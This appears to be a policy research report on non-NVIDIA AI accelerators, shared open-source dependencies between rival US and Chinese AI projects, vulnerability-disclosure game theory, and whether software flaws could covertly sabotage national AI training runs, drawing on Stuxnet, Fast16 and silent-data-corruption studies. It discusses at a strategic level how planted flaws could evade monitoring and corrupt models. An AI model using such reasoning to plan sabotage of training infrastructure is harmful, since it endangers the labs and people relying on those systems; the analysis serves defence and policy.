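*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Zheng Yu, 2026) gives an independent account of working with CANN. Yu ran two large models on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips and had to make 12 changes to Huawei's plug-in before both worked. The chips also sometimes failed under heavy load, and the error codes were too vague to trace the cause. Yu set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

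Some faults gave no warning. When Yu split a model across two groups of chips, the software corrupted the output by merging several data streams that should have stayed separate. He recommends differential testing against a trusted implementation, such as the CUDA version.

Yu used one server and one line of software, chose demanding models and did not train any. He expects later releases to fix several of the bugs, but he also expects every new version to require more patching and testing, which he calls a "portability tax".

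China Telecom's engineers met a similar problem in training. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with thousands of chips in which a model learned differently on two hardware platforms. The first forward calculation matched, so the engineers checked the step that adjusts the parameters. One framework applied weight decay, which slightly shrinks parameters during training, differently from the other. The engineers caught this before the official run because they had a second platform to compare with.

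### Russia's software register

Russia started earlier than China's state companies, with fewer resources. Since 2016, its government bodies have had to prefer software from a national register. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin banned state bodies and many state companies from using foreign software on their most important critical systems, starting in January 2025. Western suppliers were leaving at the same time, so many users had to keep running unsupported products.

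Many Russian institutions missed the 2025 deadline for replacing foreign software, and officials have since discussed moving it to 2028, or to 2030 for some systems. The substitutes also depend on foreign code. Astra Linux, a leading Russian operating system, is based on Debian, and the Postgres Pro database is based on PostgreSQL. Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped supplying them in 2022.

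Russia has not built an AI training platform comparable to Huawei's. The supercomputers that Yandex and Sberbank have described publicly use NVIDIA GPUs, and no Russian company appears to have trained a frontier-scale model on a Russian accelerator. A state can adopt open-source office software within a few years, but to replace a foreign training platform it needs a domestic company able to build one.

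### America's alternatives to NVIDIA

The United States already has several AI platforms of its own. Google has used its TPUs since 2015 and has trained its Gemini models on them since the first version in 2023. Amazon's Trainium chips have their own driver and compiler and work with PyTorch or JAX. In October 2025, Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, which also uses TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs.

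An American project could avoid NVIDIA's closed components by using Google's or Amazon's platform. It would then depend on that company's closed code, but auditors could work with one domestic company that writes most of the software specific to its accelerator. Neither company built its platform mainly for isolated government sites, so the state would have to negotiate for support for such sites.

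AMD's ROCm is the most open alternative to CUDA. Most of its source code is public, although AMD's GPUs still need closed firmware. The Department of Energy's Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers both use ROCm, so the government already has staff who know it.

Using several platforms introduces new bugs. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault in the XLA compiler for TPUs had occasionally made Claude choose the wrong words.

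All these platforms still share code with NVIDIA's and with one another:

| Platform | What the owner controls | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Chip design, firmware, CANN, MindSpore | Linux, Python, LLVM, and PyTorch for many users |
| Google TPU | Chip design, firmware, TPU software, leadership of XLA and JAX | Linux, Python, LLVM, NumPy |
| Amazon Trainium | Chip design, firmware, driver, compiler | Linux, Python, LLVM, PyTorch or JAX |
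| AMD with ROCm | Chip design, firmware, ROCm | Linux, Python, LLVM, PyTorch, Triton |

Even MindSpore's Python package installs NumPy, SciPy and Pillow, which foreign volunteers maintain. Cesarano and Monperrus's count of 392 million lines of code excludes GPU drivers and NVIDIA's closed libraries, so a project that changed accelerators would still have to audit nearly all of that code, as well as the new platform's software.

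### How long the moves took

| Replacement | Start | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government offices, city level and above | 2020 | Main round ended in 2022 |
| Chinese state companies | 2022 | Incomplete, with a reported 2027 deadline |
| Huawei's Ascend and MindSpore | 2019 | Huawei reported a 200-billion-parameter model in 2021; a trillion-parameter run followed by December 2025 |
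| DeepSeek's training on Ascend | By 2025 | Returned to NVIDIA; new attempt planned for 2027 |
| Critical Russian state systems | 2022 | Missed January 2025 |
| Google's TPU | In use from 2015 | Trained Gemini by 2023 |
| Amazon's Trainium | Announced in 2020 | Very large cluster in 2025 |

These dates also reflect chip design work and shortages of factory capacity, so they are not controlled measurements. Still, no country or company in the table built a new AI platform and trained a frontier-scale model on it within a year. A project that switches platforms when a race begins therefore has to choose one that already works.

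### Fewer users, fewer reviewers

For China, dropping NVIDIA removes the risk that the United States will use the company against it. This is a gain even if Huawei's software has more bugs.

It is less clear whether CANN is harder for other attackers to exploit. They have had less time to study it, and Huawei sells few Ascend chips abroad. But an intelligence service needs only a few chips to practise on, and it can read the parts of CANN that Huawei has published. If most Chinese laboratories move to CANN, an attacker could use a single flaw against all of them.

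CANN also has fewer users to report its bugs, and has had no public review like the one Britain gave Huawei's telecom software. ChinaAET (2026) reported that China had put domestic AI chips on its "secure and reliable" list for the first time. The listing may help a chip maker sell to the government, but a buyer can't tell from it how many flaws remain.

Staff who routinely restart a service after errors they can't trace are also less likely to investigate one that a saboteur caused.

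Attackers also learn to exploit local products. In April 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that hackers had disguised a backdoor as an update to ViPNet, Russian software for building secure networks, and used it against large Russian organisations. No public study seems to compare the security of CANN, ROCm and CUDA under similar attacks, so claims that one is safer rest mostly on arguments like these.

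A second platform may improve security most clearly if a project also keeps the first. The project could then train the same small models on both and investigate any difference too large to be explained by rounding errors, as China Telecom's engineers did. A saboteur who had compromised only CANN or only CUDA would risk exposure. A state that removes every NVIDIA GPU to gain independence can no longer make this comparison.

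## What follows when rival projects depend on the same open-source code?

A Chinese project that trains on Huawei's chips and an American one that trains on NVIDIA's both run Linux and Python, and usually PyTorch too. A state that finds a flaw in this shared code can have it fixed, which also protects its rival, or keep it secret to use in attacks, which leaves its own side exposed. Sharing code therefore discourages sabotage that would harm both sides. It does much less to stop a state from planting a flaw that affects only its rival, or from keeping a flaw secret after repairing its own copy.

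### Which projects the rivals share

In 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch. Each has a seat on its governing board. Huawei had joined in October 2023 (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). According to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), more than 250 organisations in China contribute to the foundation's projects.

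One of these projects is vLLM, which runs finished models. Laboratories also use it in training, because reinforcement learning needs a model to produce many answers for the training program to score. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *vLLM Beijing Meetup* (2025), 260 people met at Tencent's headquarters in August 2025 to discuss vLLM, with speakers from Huawei, ByteDance and Moonshot. A year later, vLLM (2026) announced that it had added a library of operations that Tencent's engineers wrote and maintain.

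| Project | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta started it | Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon and Ant Group belong to its foundation |
| vLLM | Google, Meta and Microsoft engineers take part, according to Ant Ling | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent engineers take part |
| Triton | OpenAI leads its development | DeepSeek used it in the code it published for its V3 model |
| Linux | Intel, Google and Red Hat are major contributors | Huawei contributed more changes to version 5.10, from 2020, than any other company |
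| Python | Nearly every AI laboratory uses it | The same, and Chinese universities and companies run public copies of PyPI |

An American cluster may run code from Tencent, and a Chinese one depends on code from Meta and OpenAI. Companies have an ordinary reason to contribute, which is to make the software work well on their own hardware, so this shared use is not evidence of sabotage.

### Planting a flaw that hits only the rival

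A state that plants a flaw in PyTorch endangers its own laboratories, since they will install the same release. It can avoid this by planting a flaw that only it can exploit, as Jia Tan did in xz with a backdoor that required a secret key.

The split in hardware makes it easier to select flaws that harm only a rival. PyTorch contains separate code for different makers' chips, so if Chinese laboratories move to Ascend and American ones stay with NVIDIA and Google, a flaw in the code for one maker's chips would affect only one side. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American security company Recorded Future, argues more broadly that China will have less to lose from attacks on Western software as it gives up American technology.

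Whoever plants a flaw also has to get it past the other side's engineers, who can read every proposed change. If they trace it to a company, that company could lose its place in the project. But nobody has publicly identified whoever used the name Jia Tan to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, so someone careful may not expect to be caught.

### A payoff table for flaws that both sides can find

Most flaws are accidents, and a state that finds one has to decide whether to report it. Suppose states A and B run the same package, which contains ten exploitable flaws. Each state finds four that the other misses, and both find the remaining two.

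Each side chooses either to report every flaw it finds or to keep them all secret. If either side reports a flaw, the maintainers fix it and both sides install the fix before anyone can attack. A side that keeps a flaw secret uses it against the rival and leaves its own copy unrepaired. The attacker gains 2 points from each attack, and the victim loses 3.

| | B reports | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A 0, B 0 | A −12, B +8 |
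| A keeps | A +8, B −12 | A −6, B −6 |

If neither project discloses the flaws it finds, A gains 8 from the four flaws that only it found and loses 12 from the four that only B found. It also gains 4 and loses 6 from the two flaws that both found, for a total of −6.

Whatever B does, A does better by keeping, since +8 beats 0 and −6 beats −12. The same is true for B, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and both end up at −6 when they could have had 0.

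The result depends on the assumptions. In each row below, both sides still get 0 if both report, and each pair lists A's points first.

| Case | Found by A alone, B alone, both | A reports, B keeps | A keeps, B reports | Both keep | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4, 4, 2 | −12, +8 | +8, −12 | −6, −6 | Both keep |
| Both find mostly the same flaws | 1, 1, 8 | −3, +2 | +2, −3 | −9, −9 | One reports, the other keeps |
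| A repairs its own copy | 4, 4, 2 | −12, +8 | +8, −12 | 0, −10 | Both keep |
| A's AI finds flaws faster | 6, 1, 3 | −3, +2 | +12, −18 | +6, −19 | A keeps, B reports |

When rival projects A and B find mostly the same flaws, keeping them secret is dangerous because the other side probably has them too. Each side would still prefer that the other report them. A can remove this danger for itself with a private fork, a separate copy of the code that it maintains and repairs in secret. If A also finds flaws faster than B, it does better when both keep what they find secret (+6) than when both report it (0), so it has little reason to accept an agreement to report. B's best reply is to report everything it finds, which at least closes three of the nine flaws A could have used.

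These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the size of the gain relative to the loss. In a pure race, where a delay to A helps B exactly as much as it hurts A, the two would be equal, and keeping flaws secret would be the better policy however often both sides found the same ones.

The table also leaves out everyone else who runs the package. In the starting case, if a state loses more than 2 points for each flaw it keeps, through attacks on its own companies, reporting becomes the better policy whatever the rival does. The harm from such attacks can be large. In 2017, attackers whom the United States and Britain identified as North Korean spread WannaCry using an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and lost. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals and many other victims. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses WannaCry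 and another attack, NotPetya, to illustrate the interests at stake.

### Are the rivals finding the same flaws?

AI seems to be moving the real situation towards the second row. Anthropic says it now sees more cases of different people finding the same flaw. From January 2027, it will give developers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will reach a 30-day deadline in January 2028 (ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). In October 2026, two members of one AI defence consortium independently found the same dangerous flaw in the programming language PHP (Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*).

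Neither company has published a rate that would fit the table, and a state's secret models may find different flaws from public ones. Few flaws are useful to attackers anyway. Google's threat researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They also counted 212 disclosed flaws in vLLM and similar software. Nearly a quarter were of kinds that can let an attacker bypass a firewall, use up GPU time or copy a model's parameters.

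A state also can't see which policy its rival has chosen. If China reports no flaws in a package, its researchers may have found some and kept them secret, or they may have found none. This makes an agreement to report flaws very hard to enforce.

### How the United States decides

Since 2010, the US government has had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It covers flaws that agencies, their contractors or partner governments find. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agency that submits a flaw recommends whether to disclose it, and a secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to respond, and if they can't agree, the review board votes.

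If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or a foreign state are using it. Agencies can skip the review for flaws they bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Agencies had kept ten of them since earlier years, which leaves 29 new cases. The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that rate held for the year's new cases, it kept at most three. But the appendix doesn't give the number kept, and the government could have kept many more under the exemptions.

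The government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws is a policy that a president can change, and most of it is not in law. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI is finding so many flaws that the government needs a new approach. The current process also does not bind a private laboratory whose own model finds a flaw. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* asks who should decide whether to disclose the flaw in that case.

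The government's answer so far is Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse meant to get flaws that AI finds fixed. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But the Department of War also conducts cyberattacks, so a Chinese laboratory could reasonably suspect that some of the reported flaws will also be used in attacks. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown.

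### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that do business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists this requirement. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares the reports with the national emergency response centre, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

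The rule seems to cover open-source code too. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the library. According to the Atlantic Council, the ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

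A Chinese engineer who finds a flaw in PyTorch can still tell its maintainers. According to Binary Defense, an American security company, the rule allows reports to the supplier of the affected product, even a foreign one. But if the engineer's employer also tells the ministry within two days and the maintainers take 30 days to publish a fix, Chinese agencies have four weeks to use the flaw or repair domestic copies. The payoff table has no row for this case, in which China both reports the flaw and keeps it.

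Some evidence suggests that China does this. One Chinese public database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to manufacturers. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and thought the rule was probably the cause.

The number of zero-days in reported Chinese use later fell, however, from 12 in 2023 to five in 2024, according to Recorded Future. The company suspects that China is saving others for a crisis. The fall is weak evidence of a stockpile, because China may instead have hidden its attacks better or made fewer of them.

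### Who controls the shared projects?

Alibaba's seat on the PyTorch Foundation's board gives it a say in the foundation's bylaws, mission and general direction, according to the foundation. The seat does not give Alibaba the right to approve code, which belongs to PyTorch's maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals.

A government's sanctions can force a shared open-source project to remove maintainers from a rival country. In October 2024, the senior Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the kernel's list of maintainers, citing "compliance requirements". Another developer, James Bottomley, explained that the restriction applied to people whose employers were under American sanctions. Nobody accused them of planting flaws, and their code stayed in Linux. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate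 Linux community.

Such removals are poor protection against another Jia Tan, who could give a false name and nationality. Huawei has avoided the same treatment because it faces a different American restriction, the Entity List, whose export rules generally don't apply to public source code. If the United States imposed on Huawei or Alibaba the kind of sanctions it used on the Russian employers, the PyTorch Foundation might have to expel them. China would then have a strong reason to fork PyTorch.

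A company that maintains shared code can also change owners. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing models and maintains Transformers, a popular library for loading and training them. Chinese laboratories also use the site, but they could move to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a file format for model parameters, but the PyTorch Foundation hosts it, so NVIDIA can't change the format's rules alone.

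Packages that the US project uses are worth protecting even if China benefits too, although the shared benefit makes the case for paying for their upkeep less obvious to either government. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew its request for a $1.5 million US government grant to screen new packages automatically. The terms would have stopped it from running diversity programmes. Anthropic promised the foundation the same amount a few months later. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation security project, to help maintainers sort through bug reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The US government has committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and could easily afford such grants.

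### What a private fork costs

Like a private rewrite, a fork needs continual upkeep. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts 1,918 changes to vLLM in June 2026, or 64 a day, and says PyTorch changes about as fast. If an engineer needs an hour to review and adapt each change and works 150 hours a month, following vLLM takes

1,918 ÷ 150 ≈ 13 engineers.

That is feasible for a few important projects, though an hour is a guess, and testing on real hardware would add to it. Alibaba already keeps its own version of PyTorch, which follows the public one closely, according to AI-Radar's *Alibaba Cloud Joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum Member*. A fork that stays this close inherits nearly all of the public version's flaws. A fork that diverges shares fewer flaws with the rival's version but is harder to update.

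A state that repairs a flaw secretly also has to keep the repair secret, because even a hint can help others find the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "AI"* (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, given only a rough idea of what it was about. A state could quietly repair one sealed cluster, but somebody would notice if it did the same for thousands of companies, so protecting the secret would mean leaving most of its economy exposed.

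### Restraint or invitation?

The argument that sharing code restrains sabotage is strongest for flaws that affect everyone. American and Chinese companies both lose if PyTorch produces wrong results, and engineers on each side read the other's code. Flaws kept secret for later use may also lose their value sooner as AI rediscovers them. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) suggests that governments may have fewer usable flaws as a result.

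The opposing argument is that a shared project gives a rival's engineers a legitimate reason to change code that the other side will run. Self-interest is also a weaker restraint if the rival can plant a flaw that affects only some users, or keep its own systems safe with a private fork, which a national AI project has the resources to maintain. It would be unwise to rely on a rival's self-interest to prevent anything more targeted than a flaw that breaks the software for everyone.

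Some attackers have no stake in the shared code. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks through open-source packages. North Korea has no known frontier project, so a flaw that damaged both American and Chinese training runs would do it very little harm.

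## Would a flaw in third-party code be enough to sabotage a training project?

A flaw in third-party code could probably delay a national AI project by days or weeks. The delay could last months if the flaw corrupted a model without anyone noticing or let an attacker damage hardware. There is little evidence that it could stop a project altogether. This matters for an influential theory of deterrence, which assumes that rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily.

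*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this theory, if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, its rivals would fear domination, or a disaster if the state lost control of its AI. They would therefore disable the project before it finished. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because of the "relative ease" of spying on a project and sabotaging it.

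### How much of the theory depends on outside software

The theory describes actions that escalate from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Third-party software matters mainly at the lower levels. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough for a state to spy on most companies' AI projects. For covert sabotage, they suggest corrupting the training data or the model's parameters, or disrupting the software that handles faulty GPUs. An attacker could get the access to do this through a poisoned software package, but could also get it by bribing an employee.

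*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the theory's critics, gives three reasons why AI projects are vulnerable. Data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. An attacker could exploit the first and third without compromising PyTorch or a GPU driver.

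A state that secured its whole training stack would still be vulnerable to a missile or a power cut, but its rivals would lose many of their covert options. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because they cause little diplomatic trouble and because training is unpredictable enough to hide them. Without covert options, the threat would depend much more on whether a rival dared to attack openly.

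### Four conditions for silent sabotage

Before a flaw can spoil a model, the flawed code has to be on the cluster. The attacker must be able to reach it, or must have written it to act by itself. It has to do harm that the project can't easily reverse, and the staff must fail to notice until recovery has become expensive. The usual defences affect these conditions differently:

| Condition | Isolation | Monitoring | Checkpoints and restarts |
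|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed code is present | Lets the project filter and delay new code | Can find known flaws | No effect, because a restarted job loads the same code |
| The attacker can trigger it | Blocks outside commands, but not a trigger written in advance | May reveal odd inputs | A restart can remove an intruder who was only in memory |
| The harm lasts | Little effect | Shortens the harm if staff react | Can restore parameters, but not broken hardware |
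| Nobody notices in time | Stops the attacker from seeing whether the sabotage works | Catches large errors more easily than small ones | Help only once somebody is suspicious |

Sabotage that crashes the job can work even if engineers notice it, but only if the crashes keep happening. If the project saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash wastes half an hour of training on average, plus the time to restart. Each crash would also give engineers another chance to find the cause.

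If a flaw silently corrupts training, the project loses all the training done since the corruption began. If staff discover the problem three weeks later, they have to return to a checkpoint from before those three weeks, and they also need time to find and replace the bad code. A project that has overwritten its older checkpoints might have to restart training from the beginning.

Those checkpoints take up little storage by a supercomputer's standards. Including the extra numbers that training needs, a checkpoint takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so one for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 1.1 terabytes. Saving one every day of a three-month run would take about 100 terabytes. Identifying the last clean checkpoint is harder than storing them all.

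### How the chances multiply

Suppose that there is an 80% chance that a particular flaw is on the cluster. Suppose also that each of the other three conditions has a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance of successful sabotage is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If better monitoring alone cuts the chance of an attack going unnoticed from 50% to 10%, the product falls from 0.1 to 0.02, a fifth of the original risk, even though the flaw is still there and the attacker can still trigger it.

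But an attacker could sabotage a training stack by many routes. If each of *n* independent routes succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Independent routes | Ordinary monitoring (10% each) | Better monitoring (2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

All these probabilities are invented, and assuming independence probably exaggerates the danger, because the same monitoring system may check for damage from every route. Suppose that system has a 10% chance of missing all sabotage of this kind and otherwise catches all of it. Ten routes then give a total of about 9%, and adding more can't raise it above 10%. A check on the model itself is therefore worth more than an equally good check on one library. But the project would rely heavily on that check, and an attacker who learned to avoid it could use any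 route.

More attempts also raise the risk of exposure. If each planted backdoor has a 5% chance of being found in a year, a state that plants 50 has a 92% chance of having at least one found in that time. The discovery would probably lead its rival to search for the others.

### Training runs already survive silent errors

Faulty hardware also corrupts training. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without warning and the job carries on. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated this could affect its training every one to two weeks. Meta counted six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, an average of one every nine days.

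Neither company lost much time. Meta's job had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds in those 54 days, nearly eight a day, yet it spent more than 90% of the period on effective training. Google reported 97% for its largest Gemini job. If a saboteur had doubled Meta's interruptions and the lost time had doubled too, a three-month run would have taken roughly nine extra days at most, far less than the delay a rival would need to erase a six-month lead.

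Errors that don't interrupt training are more worrying. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines that a cloud company had taken out of service and found that wrong values were generally rare, but that some were wrong by a large factor. Such faults often appear only under certain conditions, so a machine can pass an ordinary test and still spoil a training run.

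Xia and colleagues deliberately put errors into the training of two small models and watched the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Some errors made the loss jump, but later correct training steps largely repaired the damage. Others hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. A team that watches only for sudden jumps could therefore miss the errors that do the most lasting harm.

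The same researchers calculated the most vulnerable part of each training step twice and compared the answers, and elsewhere used checks that needed less computation. This kept two other models, of roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, close to error-free training and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for suspicious changes to the parameters and repeated the latest step when they found one. That worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so the results may not carry over.

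These methods would also be much weaker against malicious code, because a malicious library can give the same wrong answer every time, while a random hardware fault is unlikely to happen twice in the same way. Xia and colleagues also compare each worker with the others, but that wouldn't help if they all ran the same bad library. Repeating a calculation can catch sabotage only if the second run uses different software, and preferably a processor from a different maker.

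### What did Stuxnet do to Iran?

Stuxnet is the usual precedent for covert sabotage of a national project, and Hendrycks and colleagues also use it. The United States and Israel created it to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It took over industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens, so Iran was relying on equipment and software it had not developed itself. The controllers were not connected to the internet. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Dutch agent installed Stuxnet in 2007. It stayed hidden for three years, until it spread outside Natanz and crashed other computers.

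Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors and switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Perhaps 10% of these machines broke each year anyway, which would have made sabotage harder to recognise.

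The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge failures was an inference. The speeds in its code matched those of this type of centrifuge, and Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet looked for, and poor manufacturing could also have caused the failures.

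Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. The security company Kaspersky said that it might have set Iran back by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. Albright's institute later concluded that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but had not slowed the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, as the Iran Times reported. Barzashka (2013) called the evidence of damage circumstantial in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* and thought that the attack might have helped Iran overall.

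The low estimates of Stuxnet's effect fit Iran's production figures better. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year setback. Iran might have produced more without Stuxnet, so this growth doesn't rule out an effect. Albright and colleagues noted that output rose around the time the centrifuges broke but stayed far below their theoretical capacity.

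An AI training project should recover from sabotage faster than Iran's enrichment program, because engineers can restore a model from a checkpoint but can't do that with a broken centrifuge. This advantage would shrink if the attacker damaged the GPUs or their servers. But Iran could keep enriching uranium in the centrifuges that still worked. In training, thousands of GPUs contribute to the same update, so a bad value from one can affect the whole model.

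### Fast16 falsified calculations

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of Fast16, malware from about 2005. Fast16 is a closer precedent for corrupting an AI model, because it changed the results of calculations and left the machines intact. Symantec's *Fast16* found that the malware altered simulations of nuclear detonations in LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial engineering programs. The attackers changed the programs on the victims' computers, so this was not a supply-chain compromise, although a malicious update could have had the same effect.

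Albright told Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran as the target, though he could not rule out other countries. The United States, Israel or an ally probably created Fast16. Albright believed engineers would have thought their designs were failing and wasted time trying to fix them. He said that values only 1 to 5% below the correct ones would probably not have looked unusual.

Fast16 seems to have met most of the conditions for silent sabotage. It acted only during certain kinds of explosion simulation, so someone using the same program to model a car crash would have noticed nothing. It also spread across the victim's network, so a colleague's computer would have given the same wrong answer. SentinelOne's researchers said that checking the calculations on a separate system would have defeated it (Paganini, 2026, *Fast16*). That system would have to be on another network with different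 security.

The operation also took sustained work. The malware could alter up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers followed the victims' updates for years. Symantec thinks the attackers may have added support for an older version after newer ones. One explanation is that the engineers suspected the software and went back to an earlier release. If so, the engineers had noticed a problem but blamed it on an ordinary fault. An attacker targeting a training stack in this way would have to keep up with PyTorch, which changes far more often than a commercial simulator did in 2005.

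Nobody knows how long Fast16 delayed its victims. Symantec thinks it probably delayed the weapon, but can't tell how the engineers reacted and notes that an expert might have seen inconsistencies in the results. Fast16 is therefore good evidence that a state can falsify calculations in secret, but only weak evidence that doing so causes a long delay.

Antiy, a Chinese security company, argues in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* that hidden calculation errors deter a rival more than Stuxnet's visible damage does. It suspects that the Americans timed the disclosure to pressure their opponents in the Middle East. One difficulty with the deterrence claim is that sabotage nobody knows about can't frighten anyone. A state that reveals a working backdoor to prove its threat will soon lose that backdoor. It could reveal an old operation instead, but the rival might doubt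 that the same methods still work.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require sabotage to work every time. They say the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race, because the rival has to spend time and money on protection that it could have spent on research. They also say the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack, because it depends on stopping the project, not on punishing the attacker.

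The state of third-party code supports the argument that securing a project's software slows the project down. Reading, patching and rebuilding software takes time, even if no rival has planted anything. The argument would be stronger if a test showed that a flaw in a common library could degrade a large model without an experienced team noticing. If a laboratory trained a frontier model on a small, fully audited software stack with little loss of speed, that would weaken the argument, though the physical threats would remain in either case.

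### The case that sabotage only delays

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks sabotage would probably only slow a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither managed to halt the other's, though MIRI calls this a limited sample. MIRI also doubts that a delay would deter a state that believed it was competing for permanent dominance.

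Ordinary interruptions set training back only a little, which supports MIRI's view. The view is weakest where it assumes that close monitoring will reveal the damage, because some of the most lasting errors barely affect the loss at first. MIRI would have more reason to change its view if somebody showed that a firmware backdoor could survive a complete rebuild and keep spoiling new runs. The same would be true if a corrupted model had already helped train its successors, because restoring a single checkpoint would no longer undo the damage.

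Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. It can also protect its project well enough that a rival no longer expects an attack to succeed, and threaten to retaliate if one does. They cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation.

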